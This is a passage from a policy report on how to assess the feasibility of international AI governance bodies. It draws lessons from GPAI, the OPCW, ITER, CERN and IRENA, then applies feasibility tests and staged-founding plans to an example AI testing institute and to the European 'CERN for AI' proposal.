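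Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) traces the trouble to early choices. Two national centres, in Montreal and Paris, oversaw nearly all the expert work, so other members felt it belonged to the founders. Governments also found it almost impossible to fund another government's centre. To attract members, the organisers had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary. Funding was uncertain as a result, and staff kept leaving.

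GPAI's members also disagreed about what it was for. The experts thought they would recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should only produce practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little that anyone could use.

The secretariat had little funding. According to the accounts, each member contributed €54,000 to it. If all 29 members had paid that in 2024, the secretariat would have received about €1.6 million ($1.8 million). Brookings thinks a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The national centres had their own money, but the other members did not control it.

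Under the merger, all members have equal standing, and the secretariat relies mainly on the OECD's regular budget. Members that do not pay into that budget were to pay €20,000. The partnership immediately grew to 44 members and reached 46 in February 2026, according to the OECD. This growth is encouraging but proves little, because GPAI's membership also nearly doubled while it was failing. The warning sign was that governments had joined on the understanding that it would cost them almost nothing.

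### A success: destroying chemical weapons

The OPCW's main task, overseeing the destruction of chemical weapons, went much better than its politics. In 2002 Russia had hardly begun to destroy the roughly 40,000 tonnes it had declared and was asking for more time. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes declared by all members, and OPCW inspectors confirmed it.

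The programme ran very late, and both Russia and the United States missed the convention's final deadline of 2012. The other members could have declared them in violation but instead demanded detailed plans and regular reports, while inspectors kept watching the work. This was sensible, because both countries were still destroying weapons and a confrontation might have given them an excuse to stop.

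Several things made the task easier than most. Inspectors could measure progress in tonnes and stay at the plants while they were running. The owners wanted to get rid of old and dangerous weapons and were willing to spend billions of dollars to do it. The OPCW could also make decisions by vote. In 2018 its members voted, over Russia's objections, to give it the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. A body that needed consensus could not have done this.

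The OPCW's success covers only declared weapons. Like the IAEA in Iraq before 1991, it was very good at checking what governments showed it. Investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and claiming to have given them up.

### Bad design or lack of will?

A sceptic could object that all these lessons confuse design with politics, because governments get the organisations they want and a better treaty would have changed nothing. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is good evidence for this view. It had a strong design on paper, but Hatz describes a study by Zaidi and Dafoe which found that support for it faded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Better voting rules would not have fixed any of these problems.

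A more cynical version is that governments sometimes build an organisation to fail, by putting it in an unattractive city or giving it no authority. Gray doubted this in 2018, because states do not have to create international organisations and would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for one they expected to be useless. This argument is persuasive for the trade bodies in that study, but less so for AI, where voters want action and a government can appear to be acting by creating a new body at little cost.

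One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the same governments, wanting the same things, would have done better under different rules. Different rules would not have saved the Biological Weapons Convention talks, because the United States did not want visits and could have refused to join even if the talks had allowed majority voting. GPAI's problems were mostly ones of design, since the same countries stayed on after the merger changed who was in charge and how it was funded. ITER's problems were also largely ones of design, though that design came from each member's wish to help its own industry.

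The failures in Iraq and at the OPCW are harder to classify. In Iraq, the IAEA's rules were too narrow, but it also had a power that its members had not encouraged it to use. At the OPCW, a stricter voting rule would have kept Director-General José Bustani in office in April 2002, but the United States might then have stopped funding the organisation.

The objection holds for some failures, but the exercise is still worthwhile. As Gray wrote in a 2026 brief, "Institutional redesign cannot substitute for political authorization". A good design can still keep a willing group of governments from wasting its effort, and it can limit the damage when a government refuses. An assessor should note whether drafters can repair each weakness or only a change of policy can.

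### Running the example institute through the tests

Each case gives a question to ask of the example institute, and the survival studies add two more.

| Test (illustration) | Source of the test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it find things that nobody shows it? | Iraq | Fail | It has no right to enter companies or demand files |
| Can it test released models if a powerful state objects? | Biological Weapons Convention | Pass | It can download open models and pay to use closed ones |
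| Can it test unreleased models if a powerful state objects? | Biological Weapons Convention | Fail | The US government can stop American developers from sharing |
| Does one manager control the money and staff? | ITER | Pass | Members pay in cash and the institute employs its own testers |
| Is the head safe from pressure by a large payer? | OPCW | Unknown | The treaty has no rule on dismissal yet |
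| Have members agreed on one task and a realistic price? | GPAI | Pass | The mandate is narrow and contributions are compulsory |
| Do those whose help it needs want the result? | Chemical weapons destruction | Unknown | No developer has signed an access agreement |
| Does it have more than 50 permanent staff? | Debre and Dijkstra | Pass | It has 150 |
| Could it lose several members and carry on? | Withdrawal study | Unknown | Two large departures would raise small members' bills by about 80% |

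Both failures come from a lack of will, so redrafting the treaty would not remove them. The founders can only limit the harm. They have already left inspections out of the mandate, and each report will state how much access the testers had. They could also state in every report that the developer may have other models the institute has not seen.

Drafters can settle how the head may be dismissed. If they copied the OPCW's rule, with one vote for each member, and five of the 12 members abstained, five of the other seven could dismiss the head. The treaty could instead use the threshold suggested for adding a function, which is nine of the 12 members, together providing at least 75% of the income. Abstaining would then count against dismissal. The treaty should also require a stated reason and an independent inquiry before any dismissal. Because this threshold would let the largest member and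 any one other protect a bad head, the head should serve a single fixed term.

That test also applies to funding. The cap limits the example institute's largest member to 22%, the same share the United States paid at the OPCW. If that member refused to pay, the three-month reserve would cover the shortfall for one year, provided the others paid on time, but not for a second. The head could therefore publish an unwelcome report without risking an immediate shutdown, but only once the reserve is full. This is another reason for members to fill it at the start.

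The design passes the management test only if seconded testers remain a minority. Otherwise the institute's head would have some of the same difficulties as ITER's. Passing the test on staff size counts least, because there are doubts about the finding behind it. It also would not protect the institute from what happened to the informatics bureau. The British and American institutes already do similar work, and AI changes faster than computing did in the 1980s.

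The institute would use a form of majority voting, which carried extra risk in the early years of previous bodies. A government that loses a vote has little reason to stay in a body that has not yet produced anything. For the first few budgets, the council could spend a fixed period looking for agreement before it votes. The delay would do little harm, because the previous year's budget would continue.

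## Reach a verdict and plan the launch in stages

The assessor now has a finding on each of the six feasibility tests: need, participation, decision-making, capability, money and durability. Governments will want a single recommendation, so the assessor has to combine the findings in a way that other people can check.

### Why a good average can hide a failure

A common method is a weighted score. The assessor marks the proposal out of ten on each test, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results.

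Suppose the example institute's founders are choosing between two mandates. They could promise to test every leading model before release, or promise to test models after release, with earlier tests only where developers agree.

| Test (illustration) | Weight | Early tests promised | Only later tests promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 30% | 10 | 6 |
| Participation | 20% | 7 | 7 |
| Decision-making | 10% | 8 | 8 |
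| Capability | 20% | 2 | 7 |
| Money | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Durability | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted score | | 7.0 | 6.8 |

The early-testing mandate scores highest, although the institute has no right of access to the models it would promise to test. If every developer refused access and the capability mark fell to 0, the score would still be 6.6. Adding up marks only makes sense if a strength on one test can make up for a weakness on another, which is not true of these six tests.

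Setting a minimum score for each test avoids this. If a proposal needs at least 5 on every test, the early-testing mandate fails on capability, while the other proposal passes because its lowest score is 6.

Some assessors multiply the marks instead of adding them, using the weights as exponents, so a zero on any test gives zero overall. In this example, this gives 6.1 for the early-testing mandate and 6.8 for the other. The order is now right, but 6.1 still looks like a pass.

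If the threshold is a score of 5.0, a proposal that scores 4.9 fails, though nobody can judge capability that precisely. It is better to use a fact as the threshold, such as signed access agreements with two of the five leading developers. Thresholds also don't show which of several passing proposals is best, but a weighted score is useful for that.

### Adapting the Five Case Model

The full assessment can follow the British Treasury's Five Case Model, which UK departments use to justify large projects. They usually write the business case in three rounds, adding detail and getting a new approval each time. The model needs some changes when several governments are paying.

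| Case | Question for one government | Change for several governments |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Why does the country need this project? | Each member writes down its own reason for joining |
| Economic | Which option gives society the best value? | Show the gain and cost for each member as well as the total |
| Commercial | Can suppliers deliver on acceptable terms? | Include developers' access agreements and their home governments' consent |
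| Financial | Can the department afford it? | Check every member's budget, and what happens if one pays late |
| Management | Who is responsible for delivery? | Say who can overrule the head, and how members vote |

The economic case needs the biggest change. Suppose the example institute is worth $140 million a year to its members, twice what it costs. A small member that pays $2.7 million and gets only $2 million of that benefit still has a reason to leave, and the total benefit doesn't show that.

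The model also has no separate case for participation or durability, because a British department cannot withdraw from a government project the way a state can leave a treaty. An assessor should add a sixth case on who must consent and what would make them leave. One shared business case with a short annex for each member would work better than 12 separate ones, because every finance ministry would be arguing about the same figures.

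### Three possible verdicts

A proposal is feasible now if it passes every threshold on present evidence. If it falls short but the founders could realistically obtain what is missing, it is feasible on those conditions, which the assessor should name. If it depends on something they have no realistic way to get, it is not feasible in this form, and the assessor should name the part to drop.

The conditional verdict is easy to abuse because almost anything, including a global inspectorate, would be feasible "if the United States and China agreed". A useful condition specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, such as "three of the four largest governments pay into a planning fund by 30 June 2027". A condition like "sufficient political will" is useless because nobody could show that it was missing.

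Each verdict should also list the evidence that would make it more or less favorable. A government that disagrees can then dispute a particular fact, and a later assessor can update the verdict without starting again.

### How likely are the conditions?

A conditional verdict is more helpful with an estimate of how likely the conditions are to be met. The assessor lists the main steps and estimates the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

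| Step (illustration) | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four largest governments and three smaller ones pay for planning | 50% | 50% |
| At least seven members with 70% of the income ratify within three years of signing | 60% | 30% |
| The institute fills 60 of its 90 technical posts in its first year | 80% | 24% |
| Two leading developers sign agreements for early testing | 50% | 12% |

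The institute therefore has about a 24% chance of becoming a working tester of released models, and a 12% chance of also getting early access from two developers.

Multiplying is correct here only because each estimate assumes success in the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments pay for planning, and ratification has a 60% chance if they do but only 10% if they don't. The overall chance of ratification is then 35%. Multiplying 50% by 35% gives 17.5% for both steps, but the right answer is 50% times 60%, or 30%. The lower figure is wrong because governments that pay for planning are more likely to ratify.

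Multiplying separate estimates can also make the plan look too promising. For example, a serious accident at an AI company might make governments more willing to pay for testing but make the company's lawyers less willing to share models.

The overall estimate also depends on how many steps the plan is divided into. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give only a 35% chance overall, so a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it finely enough. A long list of steps also tends to leave out other routes. For example, if too few parliaments ratified, the willing governments could still set up a unit inside an existing organisation.

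All these percentages are guesses. Asking several officials separately, before they discuss the matter, at least shows how much they disagree.

### Founding in stages

Governments can replace some of the guesses with evidence by founding the body in four stages. First, an informal group of officials agrees on a proposal. An interim secretariat then hires a few people to run pilot tests and draft the treaty. Next, a provisional council of governments oversees early work while parliaments ratify the treaty. Finally, the treaty body takes over.

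CERN began with a planning stage. In February 1952, eleven European governments signed an agreement that set up a provisional council to plan a physics laboratory. That summer, members of its accelerator team visited the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States and learned of a new way to focus particle beams. The council then changed its plans to aim for a much more powerful machine. The change cost little because construction hadn't started and the governments hadn't divided up the parts, as ITER's members did.

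The provisional council chose Geneva as the site in October 1952. Twelve governments signed the permanent convention in July 1953, including Britain, which had not signed the first agreement. To take effect, the convention needed ratification by seven countries, including Switzerland, that would together pay at least 75% of the budget. It took effect on 29 September 1954, just over two and a half years after the provisional agreement.

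The founders took some risks. Builders broke ground in May 1954, before the convention took effect. The provisional council then ceased to exist a few days before the permanent one first met, and Edoardo Amaldi, the provisional council's secretary-general, held the assets in the meantime. A modern treaty should specify who owns the computers and test data during a handover.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) had a harder start. Seventy-five countries signed its statute in Bonn in January 2009, and their preparatory commission met the next day. In June it chose Abu Dhabi as the interim headquarters and Hélène Pelosse, a French official, as interim head. The statute took effect in July 2010 after 25 ratifications, and the commission handed over to a permanent assembly in April 2011.

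IRENA's commission relied on voluntary contributions and had money problems, and Hélène Pelosse, the interim director-general, resigned in October 2010. The money problems are a good reason for the example institute's founders to collect money before hiring. IRENA's interim headquarters also became its permanent one, which is a good reason to treat any temporary choice of city as possibly permanent.

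### Could philanthropists pay for the start?

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes starting without waiting for governments. One or more philanthropists would give tens of millions of dollars for three years. The money would pay for 50 to 60 experts in one place to help countries write compatible AI laws, coordinate technical standards and support research in the public interest.

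The price is reasonable, at about $46 million over three years for 55 experts, based on the example institute's $280,000 a year for each technical post. Harris and Deb also planned how the project would end better than many proposals do. The staff would record what worked and what failed, recommend a successor, and perhaps hand the institution to the UN. Their precedent is Ted Turner's 1997 gift of $1 billion for UN causes, which led to a foundation that channelled further donations to UN agencies.

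Philanthropic money is fast, but if governments pay nothing during the interim period, the founders won't learn whether those governments will pay later. Harris and Deb accept that a lasting body needs a democratic mandate, and the word "interim" in the name is meant to acknowledge this. But the UN would have to approve a transfer, and it might not want to take on another payroll after nearly running out of cash in 2026.

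For the example institute, philanthropists could pay up to half the cost of the interim secretariat if governments paid the rest. The institute's rule that no donor may pay more than 25% of a project's cost should apply from the start.

### Limits for each stage

Each stage needs an entry condition, a spending limit and a stopping rule. The founders should agree on all of them at the start, before anyone's job depends on whether the project continues.

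| Stage (illustration) | Entry condition | Spending limit | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal group, six months | Five governments each assign an official | $0.5 million | Stop unless three of the four largest governments and three smaller ones pay for planning |
| Interim secretariat, 18 months | Those six governments have paid | $5.2 million | Stop unless seven governments with 70% of the income sign the treaty and an interim agreement |
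| Provisional council, two years | The signatures, and the first year's money in the bank | $17.6 million a year | Close after two years, unless members vote for a single one-year extension |
| Treaty body | Seven ratifications from members with 70% of the income | $70 million a year, plus the remaining $30 million of the start-up budget | Review after five years, and close if no member can name a decision that a report changed |

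The secretariat can spend up to the cost of the 12-person planning team plus a 15% contingency. The provisional council gets a quarter of the full running budget, enough for about 37 staff at the institute's average cost per employee. The council should rent secure rooms and delay construction until the treaty is in force.

With the extension, members could spend $58.5 million before the treaty takes effect, about ten months of full running costs. If all 12 paid by the treaty's formula, the largest member's share would be $12.9 million. That is a lot to lose, but members would lose much more if they learned only in the institute's third year that parliaments will not pay.

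These stages take four years, or five with the extension, and AI could change a great deal in that time. The interim secretariat should therefore test released models during its first year. These pilot tests would give members useful results early and replace the guesses in the cost estimate with real computing bills.

Stopping rules are hard to obey because once governments have spent $5 million, officials will argue that closing would waste it, although the money is gone either way. Closure should therefore be automatic unless members vote to continue, and a national audit office should check whether they have met the condition for continuing.

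### When an interim body never ends

The preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation has been working to set up that organisation since 1996. It runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but it still has no power to inspect a suspected test site.

The commission is useful, and closing it in 2000 because of a strict deadline would have been a mistake. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lasted even longer than intended. Twenty-three governments agreed in 1947 to apply it provisionally while they waited for a proposed International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organisation, but members used GATT to cut tariffs for nearly half a century, until the World Trade Organization replaced it as an institution in 1995.

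An interim body that lasts for decades is a problem mainly when its useful work hides that it lacks powers its members need. The example institute's provisional council could test released models indefinitely. Governments would then have less reason to ratify the treaty, because they would already be getting reports. But the testers would lack the treaty's immunity from lawsuits, and members would have no lasting duty to pay. These gaps might become obvious only when a developer sued over a report or a large government stopped paying.

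The interim agreement should therefore list what the provisional council cannot do, and every report should repeat the list. Members could extend the agreement to give a late parliament time to ratify, as CERN's governments did in 1953, but should do so only once. If ratification still failed, they could transfer the testers to an existing organisation or openly found a smaller body with the powers they were willing to grant.

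### Verdict on the example institute

The institute's verdict fits on one page.

| Item (illustration) | Finding |
|---|---|
| Proposal | 12 members and 150 staff, testing advanced AI models without inspection powers |
| Verdict | Feasible for released models if four conditions hold; not feasible as a guaranteed tester of unreleased models |
| Need | Pass: most governments cannot test frontier models themselves |
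| Participation | Open: no government has committed money |
| Decision-making | Pass, if the treaty includes the proposed voting and dismissal rules |
| Capability | Pass for released models, if recruitment succeeds; fail for unreleased ones, which developers or the US government can withhold |
| Money | Pass on paper: compulsory contributions cover $70 million a year, and the council holds another $18 million for overruns |
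| Durability | Open: two large departures would raise small members' bills by about 80% |
| Chance of success | About 24% for released models, and 12% with early access from two developers as well |
| Next step | An informal group for six months, with a limit of $0.5 million |
| Next review | 30 June 2027 |

The four conditions are:

1. By 30 June 2027, three of the four largest governments and three smaller ones pay for planning.
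2. By the end of 2028, seven governments with 70% of the income sign the treaty, after telling the others whether they would stay if Washington objected.
3. The signed treaty requires both a majority of members and 70% of the income for ordinary decisions, and protects the head from dismissal by a few large payers.
4. Members fill the three-month reserve of $17.6 million before the treaty body publishes its first report.

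If two developers signed access agreements and Washington consented, the institute could reasonably add early tests of those developers' models to its promises. The verdict should get worse if two of the four largest governments refused to pay, because the remaining ten members would provide at most 70% of the income and might all have to ratify. It should also get worse if several members decided to build full national teams, because testers are scarce.

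### Verdict on "CERN for AI"

CFG's blueprint for a European AI laboratory is unusually detailed, so an assessor can apply the same form to it. CFG describes it as a starting point after five months of research and leaves some figures for the founding members to negotiate.

| Test | What the blueprint specifies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Research on trustworthy general-purpose AI, with at least 25% of resources for basic science | Pass |
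| Participation | European founders plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada; tiers for later members; penalties up to expulsion | Open |
| Decision-making | A board of governments with votes partly weighted by investment, and a supermajority for major decisions | Open, because the exact majority is undecided |
| Capability | Competitive pay, and in-house teams for sensitive research | Open |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, governments and companies | Fail on present commitments |
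| Durability | A plan that sets triggers for changing the governance as AI advances; long-term pledges like CERN's | Open |

The evidence on joint undertakings, the legal form CFG recommends, is mixed. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing joint undertaking, was operating ten months after its formal proposal. But EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, after missing its recruitment target. EuroHPC attributed this to its small administrative staff and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. CFG attributes EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance, and separately warns the new laboratory not to copy the hiring restrictions that EuroHPC chose for itself. Under the earlier cost estimate, the laboratory would still have to recruit 3,000 people.

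Europe has started a smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment in a non-profit research laboratory. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is about a thirtieth of what the blueprint asks for.

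The Commission also has a virtual institute called RAISE, which gives scientists AI tools. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) called it a planned "CERN for AI". Its pilot has €107 million, and the Commission plans to expand it in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. Max Reddel, who co-wrote the blueprint, complained in the Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma* that the strategy behind RAISE was "trying to do too many things at once".

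Small projects may use up the political interest in a large one. Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI' to aid research* (2024) reports that when the advisers proposed a similar distributed institute in 2024, the AI researcher Holger Hoos warned that governments could create it by rebranding weak existing programmes. Expanding a pilot because a new budget period has begun, whatever its results, would do little to reduce that risk.

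The full "CERN for AI" is therefore not feasible at present. Europe could afford it, since €10–12 billion a year is less than 0.1% of the EU's economic output, but governments have not promised anything close to that. A smaller laboratory that studies how to make AI trustworthy, without trying to match the largest companies' computing power, looks feasible if the new initiative's money arrives and the laboratory can hire good researchers.

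Binding pledges that cover the first three years and the later replacement of the chips would change the verdict on the full plan. The negotiations on the 2028–2034 budget are the obvious time to look for them. In the meantime, the seven governments could state publicly what results their new laboratory must achieve before they consider increasing its funding thirtyfold.
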